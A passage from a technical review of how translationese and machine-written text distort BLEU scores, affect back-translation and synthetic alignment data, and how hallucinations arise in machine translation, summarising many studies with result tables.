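BLEU behaves differently. In Graham and colleagues' data, German-to-English systems scored 10 points higher on the reverse portion, but English-to-German systems scored 6 points lower on it. The two directions share their test sentences, so the higher scores in both were for sentences first written in English. The choice of sentences evidently affected BLEU more than the direction of translation did, so we can learn little about translationese by comparing raw BLEU scores between the portions.

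A competition mainly needs to rank the systems correctly, and human ratings remained fairly reliable for this. The correlation between systems' human scores on the two portions was above 0.93 in 24 of 28 competitions, and 0.70 at worst. For BLEU, the lowest correlation was 0.11. Graham and colleagues recommended leaving reverse sentences out of future tests, and WMT has done so for most directions since 2019.

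### BLEU by origin of the text

Splitting the test sets also changed the measured effect of back-translation. In *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020) trained English–German systems on 5.2 million real sentence pairs and English–French systems on 32.8 million. They then trained new systems on the same data plus 25 million back-translated news sentences. To imitate a language with little data, they repeated the experiment with 200,000 real pairs and 1 million back-translations. The table shows how back-translation changed BLEU on four of their test sets.

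| Direction and test year | All real pairs, original text | All real pairs, translationese | 200,000 real pairs, original text | 200,000 real pairs, translationese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French, 2014 | −12.1 | +6.1 | +4.5 | +10.3 |
| French to English, 2014 | −4.7 | +5.6 | +4.5 | +10.5 |
| English to German, 2018 | −5.9 | +3.8 | +5.4 | +8.3 |
| German to English, 2018 | −1.0 | +10.4 | +10.7 | +21.1 |

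Marie and colleagues found that with the full real data, back-translation lowered the score on original text in all 32 comparisons. With 200,000 real pairs, it raised the score on both original and translated text in every test. They conclude that systems trained on the full data overfit to features of machine-translated input, so they get better at translating translations but worse at translating original text. A system with little real data gains so much from seeing more of the target language that the gain outweighs any such loss. Its back-translations are also so poor that they hardly resemble human translationese.

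On test sets from 2014 onwards, back-translation raised scores on translationese in all 12 comparisons, by 5.3 points on average. On earlier test sets, it raised them in only half of 18 comparisons, and the average gain was 0.1 points. Marie and colleagues suggest that the translationese varied in character from year to year.

The references offer a simpler explanation. The older test sets included sentences from third languages, and Marie and colleagues counted these as translationese. If a sentence was first written in Czech, its French and English versions are both translations, so the system's output is scored against a translated reference. When Bogoychev and Sennrich tested French to English on the same years without such sentences, back-translation raised the score on the reverse portion by 3.0 to 6.0 points. Marie and colleagues report changes between −1.6 and +0.5 for those years.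 The two groups' systems differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a translated source doesn't produce the large gains unless the reference is natural.

### Double translations and professional raters

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) separated the two influences with an experiment in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*. For each direction, they took 500 original and 500 reverse sentences and paid professional translators to translate each translation back into its original language. An original English sentence with a German reference, for example, got a second English version translated from the German. The system could then receive the same content in natural English or in translationese, with the same reference. The reverse sentences got a second reference that was itself a translation.

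The table compares systems trained only on real pairs with systems that also had back-translations, and gives the BLEU advantage of back-translation in each condition.

| Source | Reference | English to German | German to English | English to Russian | Russian to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text | Translation | −1.4 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −2.6 |
| Double translation of the same text | Same translation | −0.5 | −1.3 | +1.2 | −2.3 |
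| Translation | Natural text | +7.6 | +5.7 | +10.1 | +8.5 |
| Same translation | Double translation of the same text | +2.3 | −2.4 | +0.9 | −5.7 |

Replacing the natural source with translationese made the task much easier for all the systems. For English to German, BLEU rose by 6.0 points without back-translation and by 6.9 with it. Some of that rise occurred because the translator wrote the new source from the reference. In all four directions, the systems with back-translation gained more, but by less than one point. If back-translation had specialised the systems in translationese input, this difference should have been large enough to account for their advantage of 6 to 10 points on reverse sentences.

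Changing the reference removed most of that advantage. Each system's input and output are the same in the last two rows, and only the reference differs. Back-translation is ahead by 5.7 to 10.1 points with a natural reference, but with a translated one it is ahead by at most 2.3 points and behind in two of the four directions.

Edunov and colleagues then asked professional translators to rate the output for correctness and completeness, and standardised each rater's scores to correct for strictness or leniency. On original English text translated into German, the system without back-translation had the higher BLEU score, 33.7 to 32.3, but the translators rated the system with back-translation higher, −0.05 to −0.18 (zero is about average). They preferred back-translation in all four directions and on both portions. Its advantage was larger on natural text (0.10 to 0.31) than on reverse sentences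 (0.07 to 0.11), the opposite of what BLEU suggests.

The double translations also let the translators rate each system on two versions of the same content, and they rated every system higher when it received the translationese version. Easier subject matter therefore can't fully explain the inflated human scores, though it could have contributed to the gap between the original and reverse portions, which contain different sentences.

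Competition results fit these findings. At WMT in 2018, the English-to-German system from *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* ranked sixth by BLEU but first with human raters. In 2019, another system that used large-scale back-translation ranked eighth by BLEU and first with human raters.

### Why a translated reference penalises fluent output

If the reference follows the source's structure, a literal translation is likely to share more word sequences with it than an idiomatic one, and so to get a higher BLEU score. Bogoychev and Sennrich give an example from French, where the source is *Espérons que cela ne sera pas le cas*:

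- Reference, by a human translator: "Let us hope that this is not the case."
- System without synthetic data: "Let us hope that will not be the case."
- System with back-translation: "Hopefully that won't happen."

The back-translation system's sentence is correct, and an English speaker is more likely to say it than the literal version. But it shares only the word "that" with the reference, while the literal version matches the reference's first four words.

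Edunov and colleagues checked that back-translation makes output more natural. Native speakers compared pairs of translations without seeing the source. They judged the back-translation system more fluent 50 times and the other system 33 times for German, and 37 and 21 times for Russian. The rest were ties. The researchers also trained a language model on each English-to-German system's output and measured its perplexity on human text. On native German, the model trained on the back-translation system's output had a perplexity of 57.4, compared with 82.2 for the other. On translated German, the two were about equal, at 36.8 and 37.2. Back-translation had therefore moved the output closer to native German without moving it away from translationese, but comparing output with a translated reference measures only its distance from translationese. Four other automatic measures failed in the same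 way as BLEU.

If the references are causing the wrong ranking, better references should correct it. Freitag and colleagues tested this for English-to-German translation by having linguists reword the standard references as much as possible. They compared a system trained only on real pairs, one with back-translation, and one with an extra model that rewrites output into more natural German.

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, standard references | BLEU, reworded references |
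|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With rewriting model | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the standard references puts the worst system first, while scoring against the reworded ones gives the same order as the human ratings. The margins in the last column are tiny, so three systems alone would be weak evidence. But across the 22 systems in the 2019 competition, rewording also raised the rank correlation between BLEU and human ratings, from 0.72 to 0.79. With standard references, the winning system's most frequent four-token match was *sagte er* ("he said") between a comma and a full stop. With reworded references, its top matches were phrases with content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

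A developer can even raise BLEU by making the output worse. Riley and colleagues trained an English-to-French model that could write in either a native or a translated style. On text originally written in English, the translated style scored 44.6 BLEU and the native style 41.5. But raters found the native style more fluent in 30.7% of comparisons and the translated style in 24.2%, and rated the rest equal. The two styles scored about the same for conveying the meaning (4.72 for native and 4.67 for translated on a six-point scale, a difference within chance). Agreement between the raters on fluency was low, so their preference is modest evidence, but the ratings don't justify the translated style's three-point lead in BLEU.

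### Forward translation has good scores and poor fluency

The same distortion appears with forward translation, where the machine-written text is on the target side and pulls a system towards the style of translated references. Bogoychev and Sennrich tested this on French-to-English test sets from 2008 to 2013. On sentences originally written in French, the better of their two forward-translation systems beat the system without synthetic data in five of six years, usually by about one BLEU point. Back-translation lowered the score in all six. A developer who looked only at these results would choose forward translation for ordinary text.

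Human raters disagreed, giving forward translation the lowest fluency rating on both original and reverse sentences. On reverse sentences it scored 3.7, compared with 3.96 for no synthetic data and 4.10 for back-translation. Back-translation also kept slightly more of the meaning of reverse sentences (4.14, against 4.05 without synthetic data and 3.98 for forward translation).

The four raters often disagreed about fluency, but across about a thousand sentences, the differences between systems are much larger than chance would explain. The cause is less certain because Bogoychev and Sennrich generated their synthetic data by random sampling. Some of the lost fluency may come from the noise that sampling adds rather than from translationese.

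### How much of the harm is real

The moderate losses on original text are mostly an artefact of measurement. Edunov and colleagues found drops of up to 2.6 BLEU points on the same sentences for which professional translators preferred the back-translation system's output. The translators would probably not have preferred it if the system had become worse at translating natural text.

That argument doesn't cover Marie and colleagues' largest losses. They collected no human ratings, but in the studies that did, more natural output scored between 1 and 5 BLEU points lower. Real mistakes therefore probably account for part of their drop from 38.2 to 26.1 on English to French. Bogoychev and Sennrich found one possible kind of mistake when they read their own systems' output. Their back-translation system sometimes copied French sentences that confused it into the output untranslated, while their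 forward-translation system never did this on original French. The method of generating back-translations may matter too, since Marie and colleagues used beam search, whereas Edunov and colleagues' English-to-German system learned from sampled back-translations. Tagging the synthetic sources removes nearly all of the loss, but that doesn't settle the cause, because a tag could suppress mistakes as well as change the style.

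Researchers also dispute how much of the effect is due to style. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Language Coverage Bias for Neural Machine Translation*, attribute part of it to differences in what newspapers in each language write about. They trained one Chinese-to-English system on pairs first written in Chinese and another on pairs first written in English. Raters preferred the first system's output on 37% of sentences and the second's on 21%, and the second tended to drop names and other important content. People had translated these pairs, so the result is only indirect evidence about back-translation, but the omissions lose meaning and would be errors whichever reference translation was used.

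The same experiment weakens the perplexity evidence for fluency. Output from the system trained on English-original pairs had 16% lower perplexity, but the gap shrank to 6% when Wang and colleagues replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with grammatical labels. Much of the apparent fluency therefore came from familiar vocabulary. This doesn't affect the direct human judgements of fluency. Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022) add in *Original or Translated?* that most earlier conclusions about translationese rest on correlations, and that researchers had neglected whether the training and test pairs were translated in the same direction.

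The translationese argument is a weak reason to worry about stilted text in a model's training input, but a stronger reason to worry about it in the text the model learns to write. Back-translation trains a system on enormous amounts of stilted source text, and professional translators still preferred its translations of natural text. But in Bogoychev and Sennrich's test, systems trained to produce machine-translated text wrote the least fluent English, and BLEU scores computed against translated references did not show the loss of fluency.

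## Machine style in synthetic prompts and responses

Most English alignment data was not translated from another language, so it can't contain translationese in the strict sense, but it may have a machine style of its own. If the pattern from translation holds, that style should do more harm in responses than in prompts.

### What real users type

Much of what researchers know about real prompts comes from two public logs. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes how WildChat began as a million ChatGPT conversations from between April 2023 and May 2024 that users agreed to share. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models. Many of these conversations come from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), WildChat is closer to everyday use and has longer conversations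 with more complex instructions, while LMSYS-Chat-1M has more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

Both logs are messy. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* removed toxic conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that 38% of the remaining 732,392 opening messages were duplicates. WildChat has since grown to 3.2 million conversations, and *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that WildChat's longest prompts are mostly attempts to break a model's safety rules, coding requests, and writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text.

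Language models write much tidier prompts than real users do. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model that played the user of a search assistant wrote long, polite, complete requests, averaging 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. A classifier could tell the simulated messages from the real ones with an AUC of 0.88. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random simulated message as more machine-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5.) Telling the model to be terse changed the average length, but a classifier could still separate real from simulated sessions with an AUC of at least 0.85. The classifier scored 0.94 when the model had real, terse messages to imitate.

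Simulated users also give more detail than real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in customer service. The simulated customers volunteered the relevant details at the start, cooperated when the agent made mistakes, and showed no real frustration. *Synthetic Query Generation using Large Language Models for Virtual Assistants* (2024) found similarly excessive detail in requests for music. The models generated requests from a description of each artist, so the requests often named particular songs or albums, while the most common real requests were more generic. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large overall gap between simulated and real users.

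Researchers built most of these simulators to test assistants, not to train them. But some alignment pipelines use the same technique, including the one in which Banerjee and colleagues had a small model play the user. *Self-Instruct* and similar methods have a related weakness. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists poor topic variety and uneven difficulty as problems with synthetic instructions.

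### Training on real and synthetic prompts

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets* provides the cleanest test of whether these differences make synthetic prompts worse training data. Its real prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and its synthetic ones from Magpie, which gives a chat model only the formatting that precedes a user's message and lets the model write the message. In the comparisons below, the same model wrote the responses to both kinds of prompt, and the datasets were the same size. The model trained on each dataset was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The scores are from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates answers to 80 two-turn tasks from 1 to 10.

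| Model that wrote the responses | Examples | Real prompts | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 |

Repeated runs varied by only about 0.1, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Selection may explain part of them, but probably not much. The researchers kept the examples that a model rated highest from a pool of about 453,000 real prompts, but the student still scored 6.40 with the whole Gemma pool, without this selection.

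The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was the exception among the four base models, scoring 6.85 with a Magpie dataset and 6.49 with real prompts. That Magpie dataset had several turns per conversation, while the real-prompt data had only one. On the first turn alone, the model scored higher with real prompts, 7.50 to 7.16.

Real prompts therefore seem to be better training data, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of their style, because they also differ in topic from synthetic prompts. A fuller experiment would train one student on each kind of prompt and test both students on both kinds, to see whether each does best on the kind it trained on.

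### Benchmarks with machine-written prompts

The reverse portions of translation tests made back-translation look better than it was, mostly because their references were natural text. Tests of open-ended conversation usually use a judge instead of a reference, so they can't have exactly this problem, but machine-written prompts could still be easier for all models or for particular ones.

There is good evidence that machine-written prompts can be easier in general than human ones. In the customer service tests from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers. They completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers were clear and patient, which removed much of the difficulty.

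Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested whether the model that writes a test gains an advantage over its rivals. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of several languages, then had all three translate every text. They ranked the translations from 1 (best) to 3 and calculated

$$\text{self-bias}=\text{rank on its own test}-\text{average rank on the other two tests},$$

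so a negative number means that a model does better on its own test. For translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, with an independent quality metric as the judge, the self-bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. When the model that wrote the test also judged the translations, the figures grew to −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55.

Xu and colleagues trace the effect to repetitive writing. In Aymara and Bemba, all three models used a narrower vocabulary than human writers, and the researchers classed 22.3% of Gemini's texts as degenerate because they repeated phrases so often. Each model performed better on its own odd texts than the other models did. Keeping only the most varied texts reduced the bias.

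When the models wrote the texts in English, where they are much more proficient, the independent metric showed almost no self-bias (between −0.08 and 0.05). With English chat prompts, where each model was both writer and judge, self-bias was also near zero for Gemini (−0.02) and Claude (0.01), but it was −0.21 for GPT-4.1, about the same as with prompts in Bemba. The researchers report almost no self-bias for English chat prompts, but this is true only of Gemini and Claude.

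*Silencer* (2025) also found that models do better on tests they have written, in mathematics and language understanding. A student trained on a model's prompts might inherit that model's advantage on those tests, but these experiments only measured the advantage of the model that wrote them. For English prompts, then, there is little evidence so far of a bias in favour of models trained on synthetic ones. Developers can avoid the risk by testing on real requests. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), for example, is a benchmark of 1,024 tasks selected from over a million logged conversations.

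### Vocabulary and grammar in model-written responses

Machine translation systems lose vocabulary even under favourable conditions. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained English–French and English–Spanish systems on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then had them translate the source sentences they were trained on. The training data included a human translation of each sentence, so unfamiliar material couldn't explain any loss. Words outside the 2,000 most common made up 13.6% of the human French text but 11.8% of the best system's. For English translated from French, the share fell from 12.1% to 10.7%. Every system they tested lost rare words.

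The likely reason is that a system exaggerates whatever is already frequent. Suppose that translators render a word with one synonym 60% of the time and with another 40% of the time. A system that always writes the likeliest word will use the first synonym every time, although it has learned the proportions correctly. (How much is lost depends on how the system chooses words from its probabilities.)

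Language models have a distinctive style too. In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart and colleagues gave six models 500 words of human text, had them write the next 500, and counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, as in GPT-4o's "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives). *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) cites another finding from the same study, that GPT-4o used words such as "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate. A classifier using the 66 features identified which of the six models, or a human, had written a text 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

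This style differs from translationese, which tends to be plain, with a lower share of content words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that model-modified scientific text had more complex syntax and more content words than human text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as essays written alone, along with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut the pronouns in existing essays by 31% to 56%. People who revised such essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

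The evidence on vocabulary is mixed. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use more distinct words and phrases than models do. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its model-written collection and 870 times in the human one. But in one group of creative writing, *Human vs. LLM Creativity* found much higher lexical diversity in model texts than in human ones. The model texts scored 190.8 and the human texts 97.2 on MTLD, which is roughly the number of words a text runs for before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. The two results may be compatible, because a model can avoid repeating itself within a text while using the same wide vocabulary and stock phrases in every text. A student model learns from thousands of responses, so repetition across texts matters more for alignment data than repetition within one.

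### Similar ideas

Models may also repeat ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests from WildChat 50 times. It compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, on a similarity scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two Qwen models wrote the same one word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

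*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they have similar embeddings even if their ideas differ. Among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

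The best-known example holds up in part. Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. They summarised the variety as an effective number of comparisons,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),$$

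where $p_i$ is the share of comparison $i$. Two equally common comparisons would give 2. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, and 85% of them chose the river. The second cluster had therefore mostly disappeared, which makes these answers more uniform than the original description suggests. Time was an unusually uniform topic, however, and changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

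Neither team asked people to answer the same requests, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Many people would also compare time to a river, and without their answers we can't tell how much narrower the models' range is than people's.

### Instruction data translated from English

Developers often translate English instruction data to train models in other languages, which can put translationese into the responses. The clearest evidence that models learn this style from their training targets comes from models trained to translate. In *Lost in Literalism*, three professional translators marked unnatural passages in translations by several language models. They marked more than a fifth of the text in 45% of English-to-Chinese documents and 51% of German-to-English ones. Asking GPT-4 for natural prose did not reliably help. But having it polish its own translation cut the share of such documents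 from 43% to 25%, so it could evidently write more naturally than it did when translating.

The researchers then examined a common fine-tuning set for translation. In the sample they annotated, 40% of the English-to-Chinese examples and 34% of the German-to-English ones were unnatural in more than a fifth of their text. These examples came from the test sets of translation competitions and similar benchmarks, so the flawed targets were reference translations, not language model output.

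To test whether this data caused the problem, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of its targets. The translators ranked the resulting models' output for naturalness from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Targets in the training data | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference translations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4's own translations | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| References polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

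Only the targets differed, so they must have caused the change in style. The polished targets also raised an automatic score for translation quality, from 80.0 to 81.8 for Chinese and from 80.5 to 81.0 for English. Removing the 20% of examples that were least natural according to a language model also improved both naturalness and quality. Synthetic text thus made translations more natural here, although GPT-4's direct translations helped much less than its polishing.

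*Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared native and translated data for general instruction tuning. The native data were Spanish, Russian and Chinese examples from Aya, which volunteers wrote in their own languages. The translated data were equal numbers of Aya's English examples, machine-translated into those three languages. Models trained on native data did better on some tests. On XQuAD, where a model has to extract an answer from a passage, Qwen 1.5 7B gave exactly the right answer 34.9% of the time with native data and 24.9% or 22.0% with translated data, depending on the translator. Translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge showed no consistent difference.

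Translated data may contain translationese and errors, and it may cover the concerns of English speakers. Chen and colleagues separated these two defects by translating the native data into English and back, which adds translationese and errors but keeps the original subject matter. The table averages their results for four base models on CMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test written by Chinese speakers.

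| Training data | With Google Translate | With Command R |
|---|---|---|
| Native Chinese | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| Native Chinese, after a round trip through English | 57.1 | 56.7 |
| English, translated into Chinese | 55.3 | 55.8 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge may do more harm than translation defects. The Google figures support this, since the round trip lowered scores by 0.9 points and the change of content lowered them by a further 1.9. With Command R, a language model, the round trip lowered scores slightly more than the change of content did. But a round trip involves two translations, so it overstates the damage from one. A multiple-choice test also doesn't measure whether a model writes natural Chinese.

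This experiment comes close to the full design of training and testing on both kinds of prompt. With GPT-4 Turbo as the grader, Qwen 1.5 7B scored 187.5 out of 250 for open-ended answers to translated questions after training on native data, but at most 137.2 after training on translations. On questions that people had written in the test language, the two kinds of training data led to about equal scores. This is the opposite of what we would expect if translated tests favored models trained on translations.

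In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) measured the style of six chat models by having them describe 3,722 subjects that have Wikipedia entries in English, Chinese and French. They then compared the frequencies of words and grammatical structures in the descriptions with those in the entries. In the table, higher numbers mean a larger difference from human writing, and the human figures show how much two sets of human texts differ from each other.

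| Language | Words, human | Words, models | Grammar, human | Grammar, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.1 | 23.3–30.4 | 3.5 | 13.6–22.2 |
| Chinese | 25.9 | 33.3–41.0 | 2.9 | 10.3–23.3 |
| French | 24.3 | 28.7–38.4 | 3.2 | 11.3–24.2 |

The models' word choice was further from human writing in Chinese and French than in English, as we would expect if English were influencing it. Their grammar was about as unusual in English as in the other languages, so English influence can't fully explain the grammatical difference. Guo and colleagues suggest translated training data as one cause but did not test this. They made a model's Chinese more natural by training it with DPO to prefer human-written responses to artificially distorted ones.

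### Does synthetic data cause the style?

Most comparisons of model and human prose use finished models, so they can't show which stage of training produced the style. Reinhart and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and found that the tuned models' grammar was further from human writing. Post-training therefore makes the style stronger, but Llama 3's post-training used both human annotations and synthetic data, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

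*LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) tested synthetic data more directly by fine-tuning student models on other models' responses to neutral prompts. The students' general performance hardly changed, but other measured properties did, sometimes moving away from the teacher's. For example, a student could become less socially biased after training on responses from a more biased teacher. We therefore can't assume a particular habit will pass from one model to the next.

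The cause of the similarity between models is unknown. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data pipelines and contamination with synthetic data as possible causes, but most developers don't publish enough about their training data for anyone to check. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that writing on online platforms became less varied in complexity after ChatGPT's launch. That correlation concerns how people use models, and doesn't show what synthetic data does to a model in training.

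The warning from translation applies partly to prompts. Model-written prompts differ clearly from real ones and produced weaker student models in most direct comparisons, but subject matter may explain the weaker results as well as style does. Machine-written tests can also make assistants look more capable than they are with real users. It remains unproven that models trained on synthetic prompts gain an extra advantage on such tests.

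The warning from back-translation applies to synthetic responses, because *Lost in Literalism* changed a model's style by changing only the text it was trained to write. The polished targets that worked best in that experiment came from GPT-4, which is a reason not to assume that the remedy must be human text. The evidence that synthetic responses narrow a model's vocabulary and ideas is weaker, and so far mostly correlational.

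## Invented content and the limits of round-trip checks

Machine-written text can read naturally and still make claims that its input doesn't support. Translation researchers call this hallucination. It is rare in good systems, but a developer who generates millions of training pairs will collect many examples and needs an automatic way to find them. One popular method is a round trip, which translates a text into the other language and back, then compares the result with the original. Developers can do the same with questions and answers. But a round trip can return the original even when the text in the middle is wrong.

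### Detached and repetitive output

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, distinguish two types of hallucination. A detached hallucination is a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. One of their systems received a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls, and its output included "blood alone moves the wheel of history, i say to you". An oscillatory hallucination also departs from the source but repeats a word or phrase. For a sentence about pizza production reaching 30 million in 1995, the output began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and then repeated "has been in" twice.

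Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, add an intermediate type of hallucination that keeps a trace of the source. Their system, trained on ordinary data, turned a complaint about ticket prices, "especially in Stockholm", into "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." Professional translators annotated 3,415 suspicious outputs from it and found 294 hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 kept some connection to the source and 86 were oscillatory.

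### Invalid training pairs

Raunak and colleagues suspected that invalid pairs, whose two sides are unrelated, cause hallucinations, and that different patterns of these pairs cause different types. They started with 160,000 German–English pairs from translated talks and added 21,000 invalid pairs, about 12% of the total. Each side of the invalid pairs contained either 21,000 different sentences or 21 sentences repeated 1,000 times each. They tested each system on the ordinary test set and 21 probe sentences, and checked the probe translations by hand. The table shows the results for German to English.

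| Sources in the invalid pairs | Targets in the invalid pairs | Test BLEU | Hallucinations on 21 probe sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invalid pairs | No invalid pairs | 33.65 | 0 |
| Different | Different | 33.75 | 7 |
| Different | Repeated | 33.26 | 9 |
| Repeated | Different | 34.03 | 16, all oscillatory |
| Repeated | Repeated | 33.89 | Not counted; all outputs were the invalid targets from training |

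BLEU fell in only one case, by 0.4 points, so a developer who watched only that score would have noticed almost nothing. From English to German, the scores were just as stable, and the three systems with counts hallucinated on 3, 2 and 10 probes. With so few probes, the difference between 7 and 9 means little, but the clean system hallucinated on none in either direction.

The systems with repeated sources were trained on the probe sentences, always with wrong translations, so their failures are less surprising. The systems with different sources were never trained on the probes. They probably failed because the probes came from the same collection as the invalid pairs, while the test set came from the same collection as the clean pairs. A system could therefore learn to ignore its input for one kind of text and translate the other kind normally. Khayrallah and Koehn's system similarly learned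 to confine most of its French output to certain subjects.

The types of hallucination also make sense given the training data. If one source is paired with a thousand unrelated targets, the source no longer helps predict the target, so the decoder produces words that are common in the target language. Picking the most likely word each time can then lead to loops. If a thousand different sources share one target, the system learns to produce that target for any similar source. In 8 of the 21 cases, the system trained on this pattern copied a target exactly from its training data.

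### Hallucinations in generated data

Raunak and colleagues next used these systems to generate training data. For distillation, the systems translated the source half of the clean corpus again. For back-translation, they translated a million English news sentences into German. This was too much text to check by hand, so the researchers wrote an automatic detector. It used a multilingual similarity model to find the 1% of translations furthest in meaning from their sources. Among these, it flagged any that repeated a phrase much more than the source did or that also appeared as the translation of a different source.

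| Invalid pairs in the generator's training data | Flagged after distillation | Flagged among a million back-translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | Not measured |
| Different sources, different targets | 119 | 5,009 |
| Different sources, repeated targets | 688 | 7,280 |
| Repeated sources, different targets | 124 | 3 |
| Repeated sources, repeated targets | 136 | 12 |

The human-written parallel corpus had 41 pairs flagged as suspected hallucinations. Distillation from a clean system nearly tripled that number, and one noise pattern increased it almost seventeenfold. There is no figure for back-translation from a clean system, so the experiment doesn't show how much the noise added there.

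The wide range for back-translation depends on how many source sentences the noise affected. Noise attached to 21 particular sentences hardly matters when the system translates a million others, but noise spread over 21,000 varied sentences affects the translation of all similar sentences. The count of 7,280 may be too low, because the detector could flag at most 10,000 sentences, the 1% with the lowest similarity. Before that restriction, the same system had given 176,184 of its back-translations to more than one source.

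The detector also produces false positives. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested its rule about repeated translations on their annotated sentences, it flagged 47, of which only 10 were hallucinations and 18 were correct. A system may reasonably give several similar sentences the same translation, so some of the increase from 41 to 120 could be harmless standardisation.

An ordinary quality filter may not help much. Guerreiro and colleagues found that a leading quality-estimation model, which scores translations without a reference, caught fewer than half as many hallucinations as simple measures of the translation system's uncertainty. The best of these measures was the average log-probability the system gave to the words of its translation. At least in translation, systems tend to give their output lower probability when they hallucinate.

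Raunak and colleagues expected the generated data to harm later systems but did not train any to test this. *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (Dankers and Raunak, 2025) provides partial evidence. Its student models, which learned from a teacher's translations, hallucinated more than systems of the same size that learned from the original data. Back-translation instead puts the hallucinations in the input half of the training pairs, where they should do less harm. But if the generator produces the same German sentence for many English ones, the next German-to-English system trains on a repeated source with many different targets, which is the pattern that produced the most oscillatory output.

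### Training on round trips

If a system could detect unfaithful translations by itself, it could discard them when learning from text in a single language. *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He et al., 2016) proposed a way to do this, using one model to translate from language A to language B and another to translate back.

1. Take a real sentence $s$ in language A and have the first model write a translation $m$ in language B.
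2. Score how natural $m$ is with a language model for B.
3. Score how probable the original sentence is as a translation of $m$ under the second model.
4. Update the first model to make high-scoring translations more likely, and the second to make $s$ more likely given $m$.

The total reward is

$$r=\alpha\log p_{\text{LM}}(m)+(1-\alpha)\log p_{B\to A}(s\mid m).$$

Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, so the reward was almost entirely the round-trip term. They began with ordinary training on parallel data and phased it out. The table shows BLEU scores before and after dual learning.

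| Parallel data at the start | Direction | Translation | Round trip from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million pairs | English to French | 25.3 → 28.7 | 28.3 → 48.9 |
| 1.2 million pairs | French to English | 22.3 → 27.5 | 32.6 → 50.4 |
| 12 million pairs | English to French | 29.9 → 32.1 | 39.9 → 51.8 |
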